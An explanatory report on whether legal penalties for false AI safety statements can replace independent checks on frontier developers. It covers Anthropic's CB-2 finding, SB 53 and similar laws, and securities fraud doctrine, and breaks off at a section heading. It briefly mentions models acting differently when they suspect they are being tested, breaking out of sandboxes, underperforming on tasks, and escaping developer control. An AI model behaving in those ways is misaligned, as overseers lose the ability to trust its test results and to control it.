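# Liability for false safety statements as a substitute for independent checks on frontier AI

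## What does it mean to verify safety claims by deterrence?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, also publish the main accounts of how dangerous those models are. Statutes identify these developers by the computing power they use and, for the heavier duties, by their revenue. A safety statement is anything a developer tells the public, investors or officials about a model's dangers or safeguards, or about the developer's compliance with its own safety rules.

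Verifying safety claims by deterrence means leaving the testing to the developer and relying on punishment for false or misleading statements to keep its claims true. The alternative is independent checking, in which a person or body the developer does not control examines its models, records or claims, before or after release. US securities law uses both methods for company accounts, which auditors examine and which can lead to fraud suits if they mislead. The question for AI is whether the threat of lawsuits could keep developers' safety statements true without independent checks.

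### One finding, and why an outsider cannot check it

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and stated that it "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". By Anthropic's definition, a model crosses that threshold if it could help a well-resourced team take a new chemical or biological weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

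Anthropic explained that it had asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few living experts could offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers also reported weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses.

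A university biologist who doubted the finding could not easily check it. She would need the model that most participants in these exercises used, an earlier "helpful-only" version from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. She can get only the released model, which has extra restrictions on this kind of biology. She would also need the scenarios, which nobody should publish. If she recruited her own panel, its scores might differ for reasons unrelated to the model, as the chemists' scores did.

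Even with all of that, she would find no score that settles the matter. Some of Anthropic's evidence points the other way. In an exercise with Frontier Design Group, teams of a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants called the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, though specialists still caught details that the model missed. After weighing all the evidence, it concluded that the model fell short.

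That conclusion may well be right. When Anthropic reached it again in November 2026, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's system card. But thezvi also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

### System cards, safety frameworks and evaluations

Anthropic announced the finding in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and its judgement of the risks. Anthropic's cards cover a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. They also explain whether the model changes the overall assessment in the company's latest risk report, a longer document on all its models. Only a redacted version of the August 2026 risk report is public. Anthropic writes both documents and decides what evidence readers see.

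The threshold comes from a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's main one is its Responsible Scaling Policy. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and chose to treat Mythos 5.1 as if it did. It therefore applied protections including classifiers that screen requests in real time, limits on who can get exemptions, and defences against theft of the model. A developer can also change its framework. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

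An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. On a set of virology questions that include images, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, where human experts had averaged 0.221. Such a score may not reflect the actual danger. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that slips past commercial screening, because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in a living cell. Every evaluation also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester made too little effort. One form of elicitation is to remove the model's refusals. Anthropic found that even this "helpful-only" version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though it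 believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### The first step: make lying cost more than it gains

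So the developer knows a good deal that nobody else can find out cheaply. The case for deterrence starts from the standard economic account of punishment. Call the gain from lying G, the chance that someone catches the developer and a court holds it liable p, and the penalty F. Honesty earns nothing extra. A lie earns G and costs pF on average. A developer that weighs only these sums tells the truth when

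pF > G.

In a hypothetical example, a developer's tests suggest that its new model has crossed a threshold. Reporting this would require months of work on safeguards before release and cost the developer $200 million in lost sales, so G is $200 million. If the penalty for a false statement is $1 billion, the developer breaks even on a lie when p is 20%, and honesty costs less when p is higher.

The probability p that a developer is penalized for a lie is the chance that someone discovers the lie multiplied by the chance that a discovered lie ends in liability. If those chances are 40% and 25%, p is 10%. The expected penalty from a $1 billion fine is then $100 million, so a developer that gains $200 million by lying still comes out $100 million ahead on average. To make honesty the better choice, lawmakers would have to more than double either the fine or p. Making the developer also hand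 back its gain would not be enough in this example, because a 10% chance of losing $1.2 billion is an average loss of only $120 million. At a p of 1%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, and a fine larger than the company can pay deters no more than one that would just bankrupt it.

The scheme is appealing because it requires less inspection. An independent checker has to look at every model that matters, while a court looks only at the statements that somebody disputes. A heavy enough penalty makes up for the rarity of cases. No official has to know in advance how to run a virology evaluation. Studies of corporate fraud have tried to measure how large p is in practice.

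### The second step: make silence look bad

The inequality covers lies but gives a developer no reason to speak at all, so a company with worrying results could stay within the law by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, offered a reason to think that silence would not benefit such a company.

The economist Grossman imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but he can leave the number off the label. Buyers should assume that a box with a blank label is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". They should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Since buyers assume the box holds the fewest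 apples the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number.

In the formal version, a seller whose product has quality q may announce any set of qualities that includes q, and saying nothing amounts to announcing the set of all possible qualities. Suppose that a good seller, whose product is worth $100, and a bad one, whose product is worth $40, make the same vague announcement, and that buyers think the two equally likely. Buyers will then pay about $70. The good seller can get $100 by stating his exact quality, so he will. Buyers then realise that only the bad seller is still making the vague announcement, and the price falls to $40. The same reasoning applies at every level of quality, and to a monopolist whom buyers meet only once.

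Grossman distinguished laws that forbid lying from laws that compel particular disclosures. He assumed honesty in order to ask what compulsion would add, and in his model it adds nothing. For AI, this would mean that a legislature could ban false safety statements without also requiring particular disclosures. A developer with reassuring results on biological weapons would publish them, and customers, investors and officials would suspect that a rival offering only generalities had something to hide and treat it accordingly.

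His result depends on someone being able to check the claim afterwards, cheaply and in public. A claim about a diamond's weight meets this condition because anyone with a scale can check it. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, because nobody has defined "best". Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is like the diamond's weight, at least for someone with access to Anthropic's records. The finding that the model cannot stand in for a world-leading specialist is much closer to the doctor's claim.

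Grossman's model gives the opposite result when nobody can verify claims and sellers have no other way to signal quality. All sellers then look alike and get the same price. The one remedy he saw was a warranty against an event that both buyer and seller can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers can then judge quality by the warranty's terms. That helps little here, because the observable event would be an attack with a new weapon, and a refund would not make up for the harm.

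Two other assumptions in Grossman's model fit frontier AI poorly. First, his buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A developer that never ran a demanding test can truthfully say that it has no bad news, and an outsider cannot easily tell ignorance from concealment. Second, his buyers care what is in the box because they will eat the apples. A firm that buys a coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay less when the developer says nothing about that risk. Officials and investors would have to be suspicious of the silence instead.

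### The links the scheme needs

Put together, the two steps need five things to hold at once.

1. The developer makes a statement specific enough to be false. A test score qualifies. A promise to take safety seriously does not.
2. A law forbids the false statement. Many laws reach only what is material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable person in the audience the law protects. Some fraud laws also require scienter, the guilty state of mind: intent to deceive or severe recklessness. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a good-faith exception for statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.
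3. Somebody detects the falsehood, whether an employee, a rival, a researcher or an investigator after an accident.
4. A prosecutor or plaintiff proves it. Consumer-protection law lightens this burden through substantiation, the duty to hold a reasonable basis for a claim before making it.
5. The penalty hurts, which by the inequality means that it exceeds the gain even after the developer discounts it for the odds of escape.

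Because the chances multiply, a high chance at one step cannot make up for a zero chance at another. Even a ruinous fine has an expected value of zero if no court could ever find the statement false.

A numerical threshold helps a lot with the first of these links. Anthropic's framework also covers AI that speeds up research, where the company asks, among other things, whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in its own pace of AI progress. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not, thezvi could use numbers to dispute the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, although for a later internal model. On CB-2, the same critic had no figure to compare with Anthropic's and could only ask for one.

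### Who has proposed it

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a law of this kind. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. It would also make it illegal "for a lab to lie about its compliance with its framework". The proposed minimum standards did not include an outside examiner. Anthropic's example thresholds for large developers were annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital.

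The ban on lying appeared under the heading of whistleblower protection, which shows that Anthropic expected employees to expose false statements. Existing law protects employees who report violations of law, so if a false certificate of compliance is a violation, an engineer who knows that the company skipped its own tests can report it and claim that protection. Anthropic added that a clear prohibition would keep enforcement focused on companies guilty of "purposeful misconduct".

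The prohibition covered only lies about whether a developer keeps its own rules, though, so a developer with undemanding rules could keep them and truthfully say so. Whether it would have covered a false finding about CB-2 depends on how much the framework requires of the judgement behind it.

Anthropic argued for disclosure over mandatory testing mostly on the grounds that the science was immature. It said that agreed standards and thorough evaluation methods could take months to years to develop, and that methods go out of date within months, so tests fixed in law would soon measure the wrong things. It added that light rules would spare start-ups and leave room for innovation. In the meantime, disclosure would give policymakers evidence on whether they needed to go further, and a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing what they had published voluntarily. The point about outdated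 methods is a strong argument against a statutory list of tests, but a much weaker one against independent checking, because an outside examiner could use whatever methods are current, including the developer's own. Anthropic repeated its call for an explicit ban on lying when it published its compliance framework for SB 53.

Three weeks before the July proposal, academics whom California's governor had asked for advice took a different view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and others have robust means of independently verifying their safety claims and risk assessments. Its main instruments of transparency included whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations, with legal safe harbours for the evaluators.

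Within a year Anthropic had moved most of the way to that position. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, declared that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", given how fast the technology was advancing. In the full accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". The company kept the ban on false statements, widened it to cover required evaluations and disclosures, and added a duty to engage an independent evaluator who would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review. It also conceded that there is not yet a mature supply of such evaluators, which is probably the best practical argument left for relying on penalties in the meantime.

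## Which false statements do frontier AI laws forbid, and at what price?

California was the first US state to enact a law against false safety statements by frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same false-statement clause, which takes effect there on 1 January 2027. California's was the only state clause of this kind in force when Anthropic published its CB-2 finding in September 2026.

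### California's ban, phrase by phrase

Section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code bans two kinds of false or misleading statements, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law. No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements its safety framework or whether it complies with it.

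A frontier developer here is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies regardless of what the framework contains, so it closes the gap that Anthropic's July 2025 proposal left for developers with weak rules.

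The law does not limit the word "statement" by place or audience. A system card counts and, on a plain reading, so do blog posts, interviews, testimony to legislators, and the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally. Silence is not a statement, but leaving something out can make a statement misleading. A developer that reports nine reassuring tests and omits an alarming tenth may mislead its readers even if every sentence it wrote is true.

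SB 53 does not define "materially" or say whose decisions count. The legislature's findings mention the government and the public, so a court might ask whether the falsehood would have mattered to an official deciding whether to step in. Suppose a developer's logs show its model scoring 0.58 on the virology questions where human experts averaged 0.221. A system card reporting 0.57 would be false but hardly material, while one reporting 0.20 would wrongly suggest that the model does worse than the experts, which would matter to almost any reader.

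"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specific things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
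- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Losses in share value do not count. Information from the model also does not count if people could find it in much the same form somewhere other than another foundation model.

Anthropic's finding on CB-2 fits the definition well, since it concerns expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers falls outside the definition. A false claim about how much a model helps a human hacker probably does too, because the definition's item on weapons omits cyberweapons and its item on cyberattacks covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The ban on false compliance statements may partly fill this gap, because it forbids a large developer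 to lie about having applied any threshold for hacking ability in its framework.

The ban has no requirement that anybody believed the statement, relied on it or lost money by it.

### Honest mistakes, and who has to prove them

Instead of using the word "knowingly", SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer's system card claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen, and the claim turns out to be false, the claim must meet both conditions to qualify for the exception.

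If the safety team tested carefully with the best elicitation methods of the day and somebody found a better method six months later, the claim was honest and reasonable, and the exception covers it. If an executive had seen contrary results and published the sentence anyway, there was no good faith. The case is harder if the team believed its claim but had tested only the version of the model that refuses such requests, and never asked what a helpful-only version could do. The team acted in good faith, but if a court finds that it acted unreasonably, the developer has broken the law even though nobody lied.

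California's standard is therefore closer to negligence than to fraud, and it covers more than the "purposeful misconduct" on which Anthropic had wanted enforcement to focus. How much more depends on what counts as a reasonable test, which SB 53 does little to clarify. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

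The exception is also in the past tense, which suggests that a court should judge a statement by what the developer knew at the time. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct a system card that later proves wrong. A developer that learns in March of an error in its January card and leaves the card online could argue that it has made no new statement. It could not argue this if it repeated the claim in April.

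The text leaves open who must prove good faith, and there are decent arguments on both sides. One argument for putting the burden on the developer is that the exception is in its own paragraph after the ban, and courts commonly expect a party claiming an exception to prove that it qualifies. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence of what its staff believed and which tests they ran. On the other hand, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the clause as clarifying that a materially false or misleading statement does not include one made reasonably and in good faith. On that reading, the clause is part of the definition of the violation, which the state would have to prove in full.

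The same act does assign a burden of proof in retaliation cases. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The false-statement ban has no such provision. Who bears the burden matters most when evidence is missing. If the developer has deleted its test logs, their absence hurts whichever side must prove whether the developer was reasonable.

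### Who can sue, and for how much

Only California's Attorney General may sue to collect SB 53's fines, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a huge model breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk, but faces no fine under SB 53. The ban still has some effect, because SB 53 also forbids the start-up to retaliate against a safety employee who reports the violation to the Attorney General, and lets the employee sue if it does. Customers, investors and rivals cannot sue under SB 53, although the act preserves any claims they have under other laws. The company pays the fine, and the act sets no penalty for the executive who approved the statement.

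The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it, and 0.5% of the $200 million gain in the earlier hypothetical.

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer puts the same false sentence in a system card, a blog post and a letter to a legislator, the state could argue for three violations and the developer for one. Failing to follow the framework is also a violation, with the same maximum penalty. A large developer that skips tests its framework requires has therefore committed one violation if it admits this, and arguably two if it certifies that it ran them.

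### What the legislature took out

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had approved a stricter version of the bill by 10 votes to 0. Its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September 2025 listed the changes legislators had since made in response to the bill's opponents. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The changes therefore removed the audits and also weakened the penalty that might have substituted for them.

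Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. The committee pointed out that this would leave outside auditors and red-teamers (people developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses) unprotected. Both are among the few people outside a company who could notice that a published result does not match the test.

Business groups still thought the bill too harsh. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days in which a company could correct a violation before the state punished it. Their worry about paperwork is partly justified for the bill's filing deadlines, but much less so for the false-statement clause, which already excludes immaterial errors and, since the amendment, reasonable ones. A right to correct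 would also have seriously weakened that clause, since a developer could have published a lie, waited to see whether anyone noticed, and withdrawn it without a penalty.

### Redactions and records

A developer may redact the documents that SB 53 requires it to publish, where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

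The duty to keep records covers what the developer cut from a published document, but not the underlying material, such as transcripts of the test sessions, prompts, graders' sheets, or a run that the developer abandoned and never wrote up. A developer that publishes a system card without redactions has nothing to keep under this rule, even if the card is based on thousands of pages of logs. But a prosecutor would need those logs to show that a score was false or that a test was unreasonable.

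SB 53 also gives the Attorney General no express right to see the unredacted version. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. Under SB 53, the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers, or on discovery after suing, and would need some reason to start looking in either case.

### New York, Illinois, Brussels and Congress

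Four other texts deal with false statements by AI developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act does not, and neither does the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The table lists the bill's two relevant clauses separately.

| Law | Who is covered | Which statements | State of mind | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
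|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk; large ones also on framework compliance; fines for large ones only | Any materially false or misleading statement on those subjects | No intent required; exception for good-faith, reasonable statements | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
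| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
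| FRONTIER Act bill, transparency reports | All frontier developers | Inaccurate statements or false impressions in the report published with a model | Knowledge; same exception as California | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act bill, post-assessment reports | Very large frontier developers | Material misrepresentations or omissions in reports to the Commerce Department | None stated | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

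New York eventually adopted California's wording. Its legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on false statements and material omissions that, according to the National Law Review, applied only to documents produced under the act and only to developers that made such statements "knowingly". Penalties in that version were as high as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, according to the California committee's comparison of the two bills. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and, after negotiating with lawmakers, signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

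The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article. Its ban, exception and redaction rules match California's almost word for word. So New York widened the ban to statements made anywhere, dropped the need to prove knowledge, added the good-faith exception and cut the fines by 90%. Which version would deter more depends on whether the false statements that matter are mostly lies or mostly careless claims. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the Attorney General can sue only large developers over false statements. Private parties cannot sue at all.

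A small difference between the California and New York laws could help a New York prosecutor. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" subjects such as thresholds and safeguards, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A detailed account of a company's practice contains more claims that a court could find false.

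Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law has the same ban and exception, penalties on New York's scale, and no private right to sue. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The redaction rule in the engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes the same five-year duty to keep unredacted information.

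In Europe, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A false sentence in a public system card would not fall under that provision unless the provider repeated it to the Commission, although a separate part of the same article punishes breaches of the act's other duties. The provision is narrow but easier to enforce, because the Commission chooses the question and can make it precise enough that a wrong answer is plainly wrong. It is also the only one of these provisions whose maximum fine grows with the company's turnover, reaching €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover.

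### The federal bill

The false-statement clause in the FRONTIER Act bill is narrower than the states' clauses in two ways. It applies only to the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new or substantially changed model, so it would not cover a false claim in an interview or in the framework itself. It also requires that the developer acted knowingly. The team in the earlier example, which never tested a helpful-only version, might be liable in California, but it would not be liable under the bill because it believed what it wrote.

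The bill also keeps California's good-faith exception, but the exception adds almost nothing there, because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can seldom make it in good faith. It might protect a company that deliberately made a detail imprecise to avoid pointing attackers to a weakness.

The bill is stricter in other respects. It does not require the falsehood to be material, and it covers every subject that the report must address, even the release date. Its fines apply to small frontier developers, unlike those in the state laws. A court could also order the developer to comply, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a false report stays online for 90 days, the maximum fine could therefore be $90 million. But the bill forbids a developer to "make" an inaccurate statement, and a defendant would argue that it did so only once, on the day of publication,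 which would limit the fine to $1 million.

A developer that redacts its report would have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and keep the redacted information for at least five years after publication. An official could then compare the two versions without first suspecting anything, but would still not have the logs.

The other false-statement clause would apply to very large developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire licensed outside assessors and report the assessors' findings to the Under Secretary. The bill has no knowledge requirement or good-faith exception for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report. The assessor will have sent its own findings to the same official, so a false summary would be fairly easy to catch.

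### Could federal law displace the state clauses?

SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Wilson Sonsini reported that when Newsom signed it, he encouraged the legislature to align the state's rules with any national standards Congress might adopt, while keeping what he called the "high bar" of SB 53. A presidential executive order of December 2025 announced a policy of setting a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

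The FRONTIER Act bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in certain areas. One of those areas is disclosure, to a state or the public, of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its tests found and what its models can do. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk clearly falls within that area.

A clause that applies only to frontier developers, with its own penalty and its own exception, looks a good deal like a new obligation, although a state could reply that ordinary fraud and consumer-protection law already contains a duty not to mislead people. A state could also argue that "new" protects statutes older than the federal one. That argument is weaker, because the bill forbids states to enforce the laws it covers as well as to adopt them, and a ban on enforcement would have little point if it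 applied only to laws that do not yet exist.

If the bill passed and courts read it this way, a federal ban on knowingly false statements in a single kind of document would replace the California, New York and Illinois bans on careless ones. But the bill spares generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, so state prosecutors would have to rely on their ordinary consumer-protection statutes.

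## What must be proved under securities law?

Companies have been liable under US securities law for misleading their investors since the 1930s, and settlements can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The law now covers most frontier developers. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026 after selling 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta were already public. OpenAI has put off its listing, probably until 2027, but it has private investors, and the main fraud rule protects them too.

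### The five things an investor must prove

Most investors who sue rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, adopted in 1942. The rule forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids leaving out a fact that readers need if the rest of the statement is not to mislead them. A private plaintiff must have bought or sold the security and must prove that:

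1. the statement was false or misleading;
2. it was material;
3. the speaker acted with scienter;
4. the investor relied on the statement;
5. the falsehood caused the investor a loss.

California's SB 53 requires only the first two, subject to its good-faith exception.

The statement can appear outside a financial report. In 1998, in a case about the epilepsy drug Felbatol, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that technical advertisements in medical journals could support a claim, because analysts might use them to value the manufacturer. A publicly traded developer's system card is at least as likely to interest an analyst.

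### Silence, half-truths and opinions

Silence alone does not break the rule's ban on misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company with a large fuel-oil storage business had not disclosed the threat from a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under that ban, though they can sue over a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with a child who tells them he had dessert. A listed developer that publishes nothing about biological weapons has likewise made no misleading statement about them, though another law may require it to speak.

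Many safety findings are judgements, and the leading case on judgements is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. In a registration statement, the document that a company files in order to sell shares to the public, it had said that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. An investor can sue over an opinion in three situations:

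- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact. The Court imagined a company that believes its televisions have the highest resolution available because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If the competitors have the technology, the sentence is false even if the belief is sincere.
- It leaves out facts about how the speaker formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful, without having consulted a lawyer, may mislead people who assume that it did.

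The third situation covers a developer that declares a model safe after hardly testing it. The Court kept this situation narrow, however, because investors do not expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion. Omnicare, for example, could have left out one junior lawyer's doubts. Appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have since applied the same tests to claims under Rule 10b-5.

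A later case over the multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada suggests how much a company may leave out. The US Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly told the company it was concerned that the drug's trials were only single-blind. The company kept telling investors it was optimistic about approval, without mentioning this concern. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the investors' suit, because the optimism did not conflict with the criticism and sophisticated investors know that regulators and companies argue about trials. A developer could probably also leave out an outside tester's criticism of its evaluations, as long as it did not imply that the tester agreed.

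### Materiality and puffery

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) supplies the test for what is material. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied three times in public that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before the merger missed the higher price. The Supreme Court said that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. For an event that might never happen, a court weighs both its probability and its magnitude.

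The second part of the test, magnitude, can make even an unlikely catastrophe material. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion learns of a 1% chance that, within a year, an accident will wipe out half its value. The expected loss is $5 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value. The Court set no cut-off, so a jury might or might not find this risk material. But magnitude is measured by the effect on the company, so deaths count only to the extent that they lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

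Some statements fail the test because they are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Lawyers call these puffery. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, observe that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery. A case against Goldman Sachs shows how hard it is to win a lawsuit based on such statements. The bank had told investors that it had extensive procedures "designed to" deal with conflicts of interest. In 2010 the SEC sued it for hiding a conflict, the shares fell, and shareholders brought a class action. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price, and in 2023 an appeals court ended the class action after 13 years.

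Technical terms are easier to sue over. In the case about Cruise's robotaxis, for example, a judge let investors proceed over "Level 4" autonomy, which has an engineering definition, but not over "fully driverless". By that logic, Anthropic's finding that a model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" is easier to sue over than a promise to develop AI responsibly. Pao and colleagues, who defend companies, therefore advise plain, non-technical language in public statements.

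### Scienter, before anyone has seen the files

Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, so an honest mistake is not enough for liability, even if it was negligent. The plaintiff must also make much of the case for scienter at the start, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the complaint to state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter.

In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court explained what "strong" means. A judge must compare the guilty explanation of the facts with the innocent ones and may let the case continue only if the guilty one is "cogent and at least as compelling", so an investor with a cogent explanation can proceed even if an innocent one is equally compelling.

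The same statute usually bars investors from demanding the company's documents until the judge has decided whether the complaint is good enough. This is a serious obstacle when the complaint is about a safety statement. Suppose a system card wrongly claims that a model gives little help with pathogens. The obvious innocent explanation is that the team believed its own test. The messages that would refute this are on the developer's servers, and investors cannot demand them yet, so they need a whistleblower, a leak, or a record that the developer had to give to somebody else.

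The new state laws could supply such records. Pao and colleagues point to Connecticut's S.B. 5, which requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of internal reports about catastrophic risk. If a chief executive tells investors that a model is safe and later says that nobody told him about the safety team's worries, plaintiffs can use the dated summary to show what he received.

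### Reliance and loss

*Basic* also made reliance easier to prove. Few shareholders have read the statement they sue over. The Court allowed them to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects all public statements, so anyone who bought at the market price relied on those statements indirectly. Without the presumption, each investor would have to prove what he had read, and class actions would be almost impossible. OpenAI's investors can sue under the same rule, but because its shares have no public market, each would generally have to prove his own reliance.

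In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that investors must prove the falsehood caused them an actual economic loss, and that having paid an inflated price is not enough. They usually prove this loss by showing that the share price fell when the truth came out. An investor who sells before anyone discovers the lie therefore has no loss to recover.

The SEC has an easier task than private plaintiffs because it does not have to prove reliance or loss. When a misstatement occurs in the offer or sale of securities, the SEC can also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which require only negligence.

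### Section 11: liability without a guilty mind

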